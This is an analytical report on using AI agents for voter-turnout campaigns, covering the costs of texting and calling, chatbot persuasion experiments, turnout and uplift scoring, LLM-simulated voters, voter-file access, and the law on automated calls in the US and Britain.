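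Missey also recommends waiting a few exchanges before asking people to do something, arguing that the request then feels like a natural next step. This may be good advice for raising donations, and the petition experiments suggest that an AI can get people to act at the end of a conversation. For turnout, though, waiting could be a serious mistake, because about 99 in 100 recipients would never see the request, and most of the extra votes would come from them. A get-out-the-vote campaign should put the election date and the reminder to vote in the first text, then let the agent help anyone who replies.

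Missey wants campaigns to judge their agents less by reach and more by engagement, the quality of conversations and relationship-building. A campaign that followed this advice could mistake lively conversations with a few thousand keen voters for success at raising turnout. Without a control group, it would also have no way of detecting votes from people who read the text and went to the polls without replying.

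### Phone calls

A phone call leads to a conversation much more often than a text does. If 11% of people answered, as they do for volunteers, an AI caller as effective as a volunteer would raise turnout among the people targeted by about 0.25 percentage points in a high-salience election and 0.40 points in a low-salience one.

The table compares this with texting. Each row assumes that the list has one million people and that every conversation has the same effect as a volunteer's call.

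| | Conversations | Extra votes, low salience | Extra votes, high salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone | none | 5,800 | 2,200 |
| Text conversations with 1% of recipients | 10,000 | 360 | 230 |
| Text conversations with 5% of recipients | 50,000 | 1,810 | 1,140 |
| AI calls that 11% of people answer | 110,000 | 3,980 | 2,510 |

The AI calls would do slightly better than the text alone in a high-salience election, though the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The text would do better in a low-salience election.

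Automating phone calls would save much more labour than automating texts does. Volunteers reach 10 to 15 people an hour, so 110,000 conversations would take them about 7,000 to 11,000 hours. Software could do the work in a weekend. If each answered call cost 50 cents in computing and phone charges (also an assumption), an extra vote would cost about $22 in a high-salience election and $14 in a low-salience one. This would greatly help a campaign that could never recruit enough volunteers.

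Even with an AI caller, 89% of the people on the list would not pick up. Canvassing adds 0.76 to 0.92 percentage points to turnout per person targeted in a high-salience election. To match that, an AI caller would have to be at least three times as effective as a volunteer in each conversation, or get at least a third of the people it calls to answer. Nothing suggests that an AI caller would get more people to answer, since people don't know who is calling until they pick up.

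Assuming that the AI is as effective as a volunteer may also be generous. Some people would hang up once they learned they were talking to software, and surveys find that people judge campaign contact more harshly when it comes from an AI than from a human. Many people gave Ashley one-word answers, which is slight evidence that AI callers are less effective, but that system dates from 2023. Only weeks later, Sifry heard a recording of a rival AI caller and found it much more versatile and human-sounding. Today's voice agents are probably better still, so people may respond to them quite differently than they did to Ashley.

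Software is also making it cheaper for people to phone voters. Higher Ground Labs describes a congressional campaign in California whose two engineers built their own system for canvassing, phone banking and data analysis. The campaign placed 1.5 million calls at about a quarter of the usual cost per call. A congressional district has about three-quarters of a million residents, including children, so the campaign must have called many numbers several times. At that cost, the number of people to call may limit a local campaign more than its budget does.

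### Paying for attention

Research on persuasion has the same limit. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides political influence into two steps, in which voters first receive a message and then accept or reject it. Most experiments on AI measure only the second step, because participants are paid to read or chat.

On that second step, the chatbots did about as well as videos. In one experiment, a chatbot conversation and a three-minute video each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents, by about 13 percentage points immediately afterwards and about 5 points five weeks later. The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot outside a survey experiment by buying adverts on Meta, the owner of Facebook, some of which offered a dollar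 for taking part. They also worked out the cost of recruiting through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta advert, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Meta advert and a $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | $48 |

Running the chatbot cost about five cents per conversation, so with the unpaid advert, about 99% of the money went on finding people to talk to it. Free software would lower the cost per persuaded voter by only a dollar.

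Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading a voter with video adverts costs $100, which makes the chatbot look cheaper. But they assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its experimental effect outside a survey, while the videos would keep only 1%, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median expert thought the videos would keep about 14%, which would reduce their cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people on Prolific seemed more willing to engage with it than people recruited through Meta.

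Recruitment also limits the scale. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert with the payment, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, about the same as the response rate in Wisconsin. If the advert reached 130 million American adults and worked equally well on all of them, it would lead to 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes.

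The same method puts the cost of an extra vote at $66 to $102 in a low-salience election and $105 to $161 in a high-salience one, if a conversation costs between $2.39 and $3.68 and works as well as a volunteer's call. With seven-cent texts, an extra vote would cost $12 or $32. Buying conversations through adverts therefore looks like a poor way to raise turnout. The true cost per extra vote is probably higher still, because people who click on an advert to chat about politics are likely to vote anyway.

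Few people reply to campaign texts, but a campaign that texts a million people has already paid for the reminder, so each conversation with an agent costs only a few cents more. Adding an agent can therefore be worthwhile even if it produces only a few hundred extra votes, as long as it doesn't put off people who would have responded well to an ordinary text.

### What could raise the total?

Campaigns could text people who already know the sender, which may well work better than texting strangers. Resistbot's reminders to its own users raised turnout by 1.8 points in Wisconsin's 2019 court election. But lists of such people are short, and reminding everyone in that trial would have produced only about 830 extra votes. Texting 1.1 million strangers would produce almost eight times as many, assuming the average effect for low-salience elections, even though each text would be only a third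 as effective.

An agent could also help supporters contact their own friends. Schneier on Security's *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (2025) suggests that AI could write heartfelt-sounding messages from a supporter to everyone in their address book. This would help the campaign reach people, who are more likely to open a message from a friend, but the messages may lack what makes a friend's message effective. On Facebook, almost all the influence passed between close friends, and most people in an address book are not close friends. Some recipients would also realize that their friend hadn't written the message, especially if they compared messages with each other.

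Translation looks more promising. Higher Ground Labs describes a tool used in California's 2026 primary that turned English material into a personal message in Spanish or Hindi, which a supporter could send to a friend on WhatsApp. Ashley could speak more than 20 languages. An agent may have its largest effect on voters whose language no volunteer speaks, because they would otherwise have no conversation at all. The gain would be concentrated in places with many such voters, and there is no estimate of its size.

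People who start the conversation themselves cost a campaign nothing to reach. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (Caucus AI, 2026), a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people, 15% said they were likely to use an AI chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for conversations with friends, family or colleagues. Everyone took the survey online after seeing an advert or getting a text, which may have inflated the chatbot figure. Even so, 15% is far higher than the roughly 1% who get into a conversation with a campaign's agent.

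Most of these people probably intend to vote already. Higher Ground Labs mentions a Californian who already had his ballot, which listed 61 candidates for governor, when he asked the chatbot Claude for help. He uploaded the ballot and described the result as the most informed voting he had ever done. A chatbot may still bring out a few people who would have given up on a long ballot, but they are far fewer than 15% of voters. Campaigns also can't control what a general-purpose chatbot tells voters.

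Repeated contact could raise turnout further, up to a point. In the 2014 trial of recorded calls, a few more calls helped, but the benefit was no longer clear at six. An agent can remember what someone said and follow it up. If a voter was worried about parking, for example, it could text them about it on the morning of the election. That might annoy people less than another copy of the same message, but it would reach only those who had already replied.

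### What could lower it?

Campaigns & Elections reports that Apple and other companies now offer features that can move campaign texts out of the main inbox, so fewer people may see them. If filters hid a third of the texts and recipients never looked for them, the campaign would lose its conversations with those people and about a third of the extra votes, however persuasive the agent was.

Voters are tired of political texts. A woman in Cleveland told NPR that she sometimes got five a day, and that she would have no idea who was behind an AI that claimed to give her good information. ABC7 News' *Political campaign texts flood California voters' phones as election nears* (2026) described the same fatigue before California's primary. Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that texting worked until campaigns overused it. She thinks texts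 can still help turnout and that AI might improve them, but she doesn't want AI used to "rescue channels that people already hate".

Cheaper outreach could also add to the crowding that Vote Forward blamed for the weak results of its 2024 letters. A campaign that stops texting while its rivals continue gives up votes. Josh Justice, whose company Peerly sells ordinary texting software, expected every House and Senate campaign to text voters in 2026. With an agent, campaigns no longer need enough volunteers to handle the replies, which removes one of the remaining limits on texting.

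Crowding may already have made cold texts less effective than estimated. The estimates for high-salience elections come from 2016 and 2018, and according to NPR, political texting expanded greatly in 2020, when campaigners were struggling to reach voters in person. If a cold text is now half as effective as it was in 2016 and 2018, an extra vote in a midterm or presidential election costs about $64 instead of $32, and the same 1.1 million texts would bring out about 1,200 people.

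## How well can campaigns predict who will vote and who can be moved?

If a text brings out only a few extra voters per thousand people, it matters a good deal who gets it. To choose recipients, a campaign has to estimate how likely each person is to vote without being contacted, and how much contact would raise that likelihood, an increase known as uplift. Campaigns can estimate the likelihood of voting fairly well, but they know much less about uplift and often have to guess it from that likelihood.

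### How a turnout score is built

A turnout score is a model's estimate of how likely a person is to vote in a particular election. To score people for a midterm, an analyst can fit a model that predicts who voted in the previous midterm, using what the voter file showed beforehand. The main inputs are each person's voting record, age, gender, address and registration date. The registration date helps because an empty voting record means something different for a person who registered twenty years ago than for one who registered last month. The analyst then applies the model to everyone's current details to estimate each person's probability of voting.

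American voter files lack some obvious predictors of turnout. In a dissertation chapter written with Ryan Enos and Lynn Vavreck, Fowler notes that the files give race and party registration only in certain states, and never give income, education or church attendance. Past votes partly make up for the missing information. When the three used public records alone to build turnout scores for people in two 2008 surveys, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about $6,000 more family income and a 6-percentage-point higher chance of having a college degree.

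The chapter also describes a turnout score for Michigan's August 2006 primary, the setting of the social pressure letters. The model used voting in six past elections, gender, age and the number of voters in the household. Its scores averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. Fowler reports that the model explained 21% of the variation in who voted, though a standard deviation of 13 points would normally imply only about 8%. Both figures leave most of the variation unexplained. The test was hard because the score had to distinguish among people who had all voted in the 2004 presidential election.

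Fowler could fit that model to the control group in the same election because the votes had already been cast. A campaign has to fit its model to an earlier election and hope that the coming one is similar. If turnout jumps, the scores will be too low for almost everyone, even if they still rank people in roughly the right order.

### Asking people whether they will vote

A campaign could ask people whether they will vote. Rogers and Aida (2013), in *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, compared what people said in 29,403 pre-election interviews with the official record of who voted. The table shows the share of each group that voted, where "Yes" means the most definite answer offered.

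| Election | Said yes | Said no | Said no, but voted in both earlier elections | Said yes, but voted in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential | 87% | 55% | 76% | 65% |
| 2009 New Jersey | 46% | 29% | 66% | 40% |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 83% | 40% | 82% | 56% |

In all three elections, people who had voted in two recent elections but said they would stay at home were more likely to vote than people who had voted in none but said they would turn out. The New Jersey figures are low partly because that survey covered only Black and Hispanic voters who had voted in 2008 but not in 2006. In the 2008 surveys, only 201 people said they would not vote. That answer ended the interview, so some may have given it to get off the phone.

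Rogers and Aida also compared how much of the variation in turnout each kind of information explained, alongside age and gender. In 2008, people's own predictions explained 4.0%, past votes explained 10.8%, and the two together explained 12.3%. The order was the same in New Jersey and Wisconsin. People's predictions therefore improve slightly on a score based on past votes, but are a poor substitute for it.

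Self-predictions also understate how much voters differ from non-voters. Actual voters were older, whiter and more often registered with a party than non-voters, but these differences were much smaller between people who said they would vote and people who said they wouldn't. This is because Black, younger and nonpartisan respondents were more likely to say they would vote and then not do so.

### Why the middle is usually the target

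Predicting who will vote differs from predicting who will vote because a campaign contacted them. For example, three people might have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of voting. The person at 95% will almost certainly vote, so a text can raise their chance by at most five percentage points. The 5% chance could rise much further, but that person probably has little desire to vote. The person at 50% could go either way, so a small push may decide whether they vote.

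Suppose a text raises everyone's odds of voting by 4%. The odds are the chance of voting divided by the chance of not voting, so someone with a 50% chance of voting has odds of 1. Raising those odds to 1.04 raises the chance of voting to 50.98%. The table applies the same 4% increase in odds to 10,000 people of each kind, using the cost of seven cents per text assumed for Wisconsin.

| Chance of voting without the text | Chance with it | Extra votes | Cost per extra vote |
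|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.19% | 19 | $37 |
| 50% | 50.98% | 98 | $7 |
| 95% | 95.18% | 18 | $38 |

A text that gives someone a small push to vote raises their chance of voting by roughly the size of the push multiplied by p × (1 − p), where p is their chance of voting without the text. The gain from a given push is therefore largest when p is 50% and shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%.

Tomas-Valiente, Cinar and colleagues (2025) analyzed the largest collection of get-out-the-vote experiments in *Do get-out-the-vote interventions really increase turnout inequality?*, using individual records from 122 experiments that tested 256 different contacts. They estimated each person's chance of voting without contact, sorted people into five bands by that estimate, and measured the effect in each band. Contact raised turnout most in the middle bands. People more likely to vote were easier to reach,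 but those in the top bands responded least once reached. This pattern held only in the United States, where a person's likelihood of voting has more effect on the chance of reaching them than it does elsewhere.

Which people a campaign can move depends on the election. Arceneaux and Nickerson (2009), in *Who Is Mobilized to Vote?*, proposed that canvassing moves only people who are nearly indifferent between voting and staying home, and that who these people are depends on public interest in the election. In a presidential race, habitual voters are certain to turn out, so the nearly indifferent people are those who seldom vote. In a quiet local race, some habitual voters are wavering, while people who seldom vote are too unlikely to turn out for canvassing to move them. Eleven door-to-door experiments fitted this model. So do the San Mateo results of Malhotra and colleagues, who found that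 text messages worked on habitual voters in a local election and on occasional voters in the primaries.

Tomas-Valiente and colleagues found no difference between high- and low-salience elections, but this is probably consistent with Arceneaux and Nickerson's finding. The Tomas-Valiente study scored people on their chance of voting in the election at hand, so a habitual voter who was unsure about voting in a local race would already be in a middle band. Arceneaux and Nickerson's finding matters for campaigns that reuse old scores, because people with a 50% chance of voting in a presidential election may have only a 10% chance of voting in a judicial one.

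### Learning who responds

A campaign can also try to estimate uplift directly, using data from an earlier experiment. The simplest way is to fit one turnout model to the people the campaign contacted and another to the control group. For someone outside the experiment, the analyst subtracts the second model's predicted chance of voting from the first's. If those chances are 46% and 44%, the estimated uplift is two percentage points.

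Fowler and the co-authors used a more restricted method, with a single equation:

turnout = a + b × contact + c × score + d × contact × score

The score is in standard deviations from the average, b is the effect on a person with an average score, and d is how much the effect grows with each standard deviation. For the letter showing neighbours' voting records, b was 8.0 points and d was 1.6, so the estimated effect was 11.2 points for someone two standard deviations above the average and 4.8 points for someone two below.

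Uplift is much harder to predict than turnout because no record shows whether a person who got a text would have voted without it. A turnout model can learn from millions of known outcomes in the voter file. To estimate uplift, analysts can only compare groups, and the text's effect differs between groups by less than the average effect, which is already small.

Measuring how an effect differs between groups takes a much larger experiment than measuring the average effect. With turnout near 50%, an experiment needs about 78,000 people to have a good chance of detecting an average effect of one percentage point. It needs about 314,000 to detect a one-point difference in effect between two halves of the list, and about 1.25 million to detect a half-point difference. An individual uplift score requires many such comparisons. Hirvonen and colleagues applied a causal forest, a standard machine-learning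 method, to their experiment with about 51,000 young Finns. The method searches part of the data for groups that respond differently, then measures the effects in another part. The estimates were too imprecise to show any differences.

Searching through small groups can also turn up large effects by chance. Another experiment in Fowler's dissertation took place before a Massachusetts special election that was held because the previous election had ended in an exact tie. Callers reminded everyone they reached about the election and also told a random half about the tie. Among all 11,361 people on the list, mentioning the tie raised turnout by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Among 139 regular voters who answered and hadn't known about the election, it raised turnout by 18.5 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points either way. The result fits the theory that regular voters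 are the movable ones in quiet elections, but a campaign would be unwise to plan around it.

For most campaigns, a turnout score for the election in question is probably a better guide than a home-made uplift model. An organisation that texts millions of people each cycle and always leaves out a random control group could eventually build an uplift model that does better. Automated outreach makes such experiments cheap, but the sender still gives up the votes it would have gained by texting the control group.

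### Who is brought in

If some people respond more than others, mobilisation changes the make-up of the electorate as well as its size. *Get Out the Vote interventions increase inequality in voter turnout* (Enos and Fowler, 2014) summarises a study of 24 experiments with 1.2 million voters, which found that contact had larger effects on people who were already likelier to vote. In the dissertation version of the study, 18 of 26 interventions had larger effects on likelier voters, nine of them significantly so, and only two had significantly larger effects on unlikely voters. Across all the experiments, contact raised turnout by an estimated 4.1 points among people whose score for likelihood of voting was two standard deviations above average, and by 2.5 points among those two below.

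Part of the reason is that likely voters are easier to find. In New Haven, each additional standard deviation in the score raised the chance of reaching someone by 12 points on the phone and 5 points at the door. People who vote regularly may also understand the message better or face fewer obstacles.

The result depends heavily on Michigan, because nearly half of the people contacted in the pooled analysis got one of the social pressure letters sent there. In that primary, a person two standard deviations above the average had a score of only about 56%. The "high-propensity" voters who responded most were therefore close to the middle of the scale, which is consistent with the three-voter example. The effect began to fall again among people with the highest scores.

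Tomas-Valiente and colleagues also question whether larger effects on likely voters make the electorate less equal. In their example, a contact raises everyone's chance of voting by 6 percentage points. People with a 10% chance rise to 16%, an increase of more than half, while people at 90% rise to 96%. The group least likely to vote, which is half the population, grows from 17% of voters to 22%. Across the 256 contacts, they found that mobilisation on average made voters more representative of everyone eligible, and that the most effective contacts improved representativeness the most.

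Both findings can be true of the same letter. According to Enos and Fowler, the neighbours letter raised turnout in Michigan by about 2 points among the least likely voters and nearly 12 among likely ones. If turnout went from 4% to 6% in the first group and from 56% to 68% in the second, the gap between them would widen by 10 points. But the number of voters would rise by half in the first group and by about a fifth in the second, so unlikely voters would make up a larger share of the electorate. The gap matters to anyone who wants equal turnout rates, but the result of an election depends on the mix of people who vote.

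Hirvonen and colleagues found that text messages narrowed the gap in turnout rates between young Finns who were likely to vote and those who weren't, or at least didn't widen it. They grouped recipients by how likely people of their background were to vote. The text raised turnout by 2.0 percentage points in the bottom quarter and 1.2 in the middle half. The estimate for the top quarter was −0.8 points, which could be due to chance. When they calculated the likelihood of voting a second way, the middle half gained most, at 1.5 points, and the bottom quarter gained only 0.6.

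The contrast with America comes largely from how each team defined an unlikely voter. The American scores rely on past votes. The Finnish scores left these out and used gender, age, ethnicity, place, education and family circumstances, including the mother's income. When Hirvonen and colleagues split the sample by past voting instead, the results were much closer to the American ones. The text raised turnout by 2.8 percentage points among people who had voted in the 2021 municipal elections, and by 0.6 points, not clearly different from zero, among those who hadn't. The largest effect, 6.2 points, was among people who had voted in 2021 but came from backgrounds where few do. The texts therefore narrowed the turnout gap between social groups mainly by reminding people from low-turnout backgrounds who had voted before.

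Other differences may have helped, such as Finland's automatic voter registration, the fact that the texts came from the Ministry of Justice, and Finns' trust in their public institutions. Turnout also rose by 1.4 points among the recipients' housemates, again mostly among those who were less likely to vote. Counting them raises the estimated number of extra votes from 268 to 557. But many of the housemates were over 29, so the texts did less to close the gap between young and old than the effect on recipients alone suggests. Among recipients with an immigrant background, the estimated effect on turnout was −0.9 points, which may be chance. The texts were only in Finnish and Swedish, which may have limited their effect on this group.

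Whom a campaign contacts may affect who votes more than how people respond does. Volunteers have limited time, so it makes sense for them to skip anyone with a 5% chance of voting. At seven cents a text, a campaign might be willing to pay $37 per extra vote and contact those people too. Cheap outreach could therefore reach people campaigns now ignore, if campaigns have working phone numbers for them.

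### Updating scores from conversations

An AI agent could ask people whether they plan to vote and update their turnout scores immediately. Rogers and Aida's New Jersey figures give an idea of how much this would help. Among people who had voted in neither of the two earlier elections, turnout was about 35% overall, 40% for those who said they would vote, and 24% for those who said they wouldn't. By the p × (1 − p) rule, a "no" should lower the expected gain from a reminder by only about a fifth, so the campaign should usually send it anyway.

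The way people answer a campaign caller may predict whether they will vote better than the answer itself. In *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote*, Rogers reports two studies in which campaign callers judged how likely people were to keep their word. Among people who said they would vote, those the callers rated as certain to do so were twice as likely to vote as those rated unlikely. In the second study, the callers' accuracy came partly from nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception, which on the phone presumably means hesitation and tone of voice. An AI agent might learn to use these signs in voice calls, but it would have fewer of them in text conversations. The studies tested only human callers.

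An agent can also learn facts that no voter file contains, such as that someone has moved away, already voted or works nights. These may be more useful than a more accurate score, because the campaign can use them to decide whether to stop texting or what help to offer. But only about one recipient in a hundred has a conversation with the agent, so the scores of the other 99 would hardly change. Those who reply may also be more interested in politics than the rest, so a model trained only on them could misjudge everyone else.

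### Simulated voters

Some campaigns now poll simulated voters. Axios reports that Republicans use Aaru, a company whose AI agents stand in for an area's voters, to poll opinions and test adverts. It says they also use MiroFish, which simulates people to forecast how events such as the end of a war might affect voters. Operatives say these tools are fast and cheap and model local electorates well, but Axios mentions no test against actual turnout.

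Shirani and Bayati (2025) provide a more open test in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*, which simulates Facebook's 2010 voting experiment. They created 20,000 users with demographics from US census data and connections from a real Twitter network. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the users, with the more capable versions assigned to people with more education and more demanding jobs. Each user also had a fixed political stance, such as "slight center-left, rarely votes". Over 30 rounds, the users read posts, liked or replied to them, and rated their own likelihood of voting from 0 to 4. Some saw a message urging them to vote, and some also saw which of the users they followed planned to vote. On election day, the model output 1 or 0 for whether each user voted.

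| | Simulation | Facebook experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the message that named friends | 3.9 points | 0.39 points |
| Votes through friends for each direct vote | 0.4 | 4.7 |

The simulation ranked the messages correctly. Simulated turnout rose by 5.6 points when everyone saw the message about friends, compared with 1.2 points for the plain appeal. But the simulated direct effect was ten times too large, and the simulated influence between friends was far too weak. The real direct effect may have been even smaller than this comparison assumes, since the estimated number of direct votes equals only about 0.1 points of turnout.

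Shirani and Bayati point out that their simulated users saw the message for weeks, while Facebook showed it for one day, and that simulated people have no distractions and never meet face to face. Getting the order right is also weaker evidence than it looks. The Facebook study had been famous for more than a decade when OpenAI released GPT-4.1, so the model's training data probably included material about it. The simulated users were also told whether they usually voted, and on election day they saw their latest rating again just before they answered, so the simulation could hardly show who fails to follow through. In Rogers and Aida's surveys, real people often did something other than what they had predicted.

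A simulation can still run the same election twice, once with the message and once without, which no field experiment can do. This makes it useful for checking research methods. When Shirani and Bayati showed the message to only some users and compared them with the rest, they measured 3.9 points of the full 5.6-point effect and missed the influence users had on each other. They knew the size of the error only because they could rerun the election and show everyone the message.

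An analyst could use the same method to estimate uplift by contacting a simulated voter, then rewinding the simulation and leaving the voter alone. This gives the uplift for a character played by a language model, and there is no evidence yet that it matches the uplift for a real person with the same age, address and voting record. A campaign that relied on the simulated 3.9 points would expect 39,000 extra votes from a million people, while the real experiment implies at most 3,900. Newer models may come closer, and researchers could test this by having them forecast the results of unpublished field experiments, both on average and for particular groups of voters. Until then, a campaign could use simulated voters to narrow fifty draft messages down to five, then test those five on real voters.

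## What do the laws on voter data and automated contact allow?

In the United States, a campaign can usually buy a list of registered voters and text them without asking first, but it needs their consent before using software to call their mobile phones. European and British campaigns are more restricted in both how they use voter data and how they contact voters.

### What a voter file holds

A voter file is a state's list of its registered voters. Every state keeps each voter's name, address and date of birth, according to USAFacts' *Voter lists*, though states don't release everything they keep. As of January 2026, 32 states and Washington, DC, also recorded party affiliation. Files commonly show which elections a person voted in, but never whom they voted for, because registration systems don't hold that information. Someone who broke into one of these systems would not get access to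 vote tallies either, according to the National Association of Secretaries of State's *FAQ* (2024).

The other details in voter lists vary by state. Arizona's list includes party preference, phone number, birth year, occupation and voting history, but leaves out email addresses, signatures and the day and month of birth. For Arkansas, the Election Assistance Commission's *Voter Roll Privacy* (2024), a federal summary of state laws, mentions only names, addresses and precinct numbers.

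### Who can get it

Ballotpedia's *Twenty-one states and D.C. have open availability of voter files* (2026) sorts the states by their rules on voter files as of July 2026. In 21 states and Washington, DC, anyone can request the file, and the only limits are on commercial use. Fifteen states let anyone request it but restrict its use further, for example by banning people from posting it online. Two states restrict who can get the file, and twelve restrict both who can get it and how it can be used. States that restrict access usually allow it for candidates, parties, political action committees and nonprofits that work on turnout.

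Three states illustrate the differences.

| State | Who can get the file | Price | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Anyone | $25 plus $5 per 1,000 voters, up to $12,500 | No list of approved purposes |
| California | Applicants who state an approved purpose | $30 | Elections, politics, research, journalism or government |
| Arizona | Parties receive a list; the public can inspect it at local election offices | Free to parties | Non-commercial |

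Price is rarely an obstacle to getting the voter file. Eight states give it free to anyone who qualifies, and another 30 states and Washington, D.C., charge no more than $1,000. Protect Democracy's *Why is voter registration data public?* argues that limiting access would give incumbents a large advantage, because they already know more about their constituents. The same reasoning applies to turnout work, since a new civic group has no membership list to start from.

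### What firms and parties add

A state voter file is a poor contact list because many states supply no phone numbers and most people who register don't expect a campaign to call. Data firms combine the state files, match each voter to phone numbers and consumer records, and add estimates of party support and likelihood of voting. Parties add what their canvassers learn at the door.

TargetSmart, a firm that serves Democrats and progressive groups, advertises a *Voter File* with records on more than 265 million people, hundreds of fields, and dozens of models that predict people's views on issues. About 233 million of those people are registered to vote, so the rest are presumably adults whom a campaign might want to register.

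Even a large commercial file has gaps. Before an update in 2026, TargetSmart lacked demographic data for about 61 million of its registered voters and had it for only 73.9%. TargetSmart's *The Best Data in Politics Is now even better* puts the figure at 90.4% after the update. The biggest gains were among younger voters, voters of colour and registered Democrats, so the firm had evidently known least about some of the people its clients most wanted to mobilise. TargetSmart's *What the VoterBase Update Means for 2026 Campaigns* says the consumer data also feeds the scores that campaigns use to choose whom to contact. A gap can therefore affect whether a campaign tries to reach someone, as well as whether it can. These are the firm's own figures, and they count the records that have an entry, though the entry may be wrong.

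### Missing and wrong numbers

Sweeney and Visnaw give a rare independent count of missing phone numbers in *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*. In 2024 they tried to text people in Rhode Island and Ohio whose registrations were at risk.

The Rhode Island group consisted of 15,321 voters whom officials had marked inactive in 2023. Their registration records contained only 5,336 phone numbers, of which 14% were invalid and 18% were landlines. That left 3,625 numbers that could receive a text, or about one for every four voters.

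Ohio's file had no phone numbers, so the researchers searched data brokers' records for about 159,000 people due for removal from the rolls. They found a mobile number matching the name, address and birth year of 75% of them. Some of the others were hard to find because they had moved or died, so a campaign working from a list of active voters should find numbers for a larger share. But a match does not prove that the right person will read the text.

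Sweeney and Visnaw sent one text to each phone number, asking the person to check or update their registration. In Ohio, 4.5% of those texted were on the rolls by Election Day, compared with 3.7% of those not texted. In Rhode Island, about 10% of those texted updated their own registration, compared with about 9% of those not texted, a difference that could be due to chance.

The text may not have caused even the Ohio difference. The researchers' ethics board required them to text everyone they could, so the comparison group was made up of people without a usable number. The two groups would probably have differed without any texts, because someone who has died or left the state is less likely to have a current mobile number at the old address and less likely to renew a registration there.

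### AI agents and the voter file

Data firms have begun to let AI agents query voter files directly. In August 2026 NGP VAN, whose software most Democratic campaigns use to organise volunteers and store voter data, announced Interface, which includes a server that uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software. A campaign worker can type a request in ordinary language, and an AI tool carries it out in the campaign's database.

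NGP VAN (2026) says the server checks who is asking and what they are allowed to see. The company has also built a trial connection to Anthropic's Claude. One user account can run a task across several databases with a single command, which saves work but means a mistaken instruction could affect all of them. In August the product was in closed beta, so organisations had to apply to use it.

Smaller suppliers have gone further. Politogy, a little-known provider, offers a statewide voter file through an interface designed for agents and scripts. Anyone with an access key can retrieve a voter's full profile and voting history, and the documentation includes a prompt to paste into an AI assistant. Access is read-only, so an agent can't alter the records.

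A state's conditions on using its voter file still apply when a campaign uses an AI agent. If the state allows only political uses, for example, the agent may not use the data to sell insurance. It is harder to tell what is allowed in states that limit who can have the file. When a campaign's agent sends voter records to a model on an AI company's servers, the company receives data that it might not have been entitled to request itself. A campaign would be wise to settle this with the state and its suppliers before giving an agent access to the file.

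### The federal government's demands

The main legal fight over voter files in 2025 and 2026 has been about federal access. The Justice Department demanded that almost every state hand over its complete list, including driver's licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers, which campaigns don't get. Most states refused, but at least ten, with more than 37 million registered voters in total, had complied by February 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *“Confidential” Agreements Show Trump Administration’s Plans for States’ Voter Data* (2026).

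The department sued 30 states and Washington, DC. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Tracker* (2026) records no ruling in the department's favour as of 13 October. Courts had dismissed 26 of the 31 suits on the merits, Oklahoma had agreed to hand over its data in a settlement, and four suits were still before trial courts. In June a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the Michigan case. On 9 October another court struck down the whole collection policy, ruling that it exceeded the department's authority and violated federal privacy law.

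None of this changes what a campaign can buy, but it could change who is on the list. According to the Brennan Center, a Justice Department official told a court in March that the department planned to check the rolls against a federal database of immigration and citizenship records. If such a check wrongly flags a citizen and the state removes them, a reminder to vote won't help unless it also tells them to check their registration. South Carolina agreed to share its data only if it could confirm for itself that a voter was ineligible before removing them.

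### Britain's tighter register

British parties start with much less information. The electoral register lists names and addresses, but not phone numbers or party affiliation. Anyone can buy the open version of the register, but voters can opt out of it. The full version goes to parties, candidates and a few other bodies, which may use it only for purposes the law specifies, such as electioneering. After an election, parties can also buy the marked register, which shows who voted in person or returned a postal ballot.

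A British party can therefore build a record of who votes, much as an American party can, but it needs another source for phone numbers and another legal basis for using them. The Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 require consent for unsolicited marketing texts and automated marketing calls, and the data protection regulator counts promoting a party's aims as marketing. Cold texting from a purchased list, which is how American campaigns usually use AI agents, would generally be unlawful in Britain.

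### Calls with an artificial voice

The main American law on automated calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". It applies to campaigns, although they don't have to respect the national Do Not Call list. The American Association of Political Consultants challenged the law's ban on automated calls to mobile phones. In 2020 the Supreme Court left the ban in place and struck down only an exception for collecting government debts.

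In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under the TCPA, which it enforces. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), followed the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, but it also covers honest calls. A caller using such a voice needs the recipient's prior express consent unless there is an emergency or an exemption applies.

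The FCC's ruling explicitly allows no exception for technology that claims to be the equivalent of a live agent, so a company selling AI callers can't get one by arguing that its product holds a real conversation, like a volunteer. Having a person supervise doesn't exempt a call either. The FCC decided in 2020 that a call uses a recorded voice even when a live operator chooses which clips to play, and it applied the same reasoning to AI.

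The ruling applies to calls that the AI makes. If a voter calls the campaign and an AI answers, the campaign hasn't initiated the call. A campaign could therefore text people a number to call with questions about voting.

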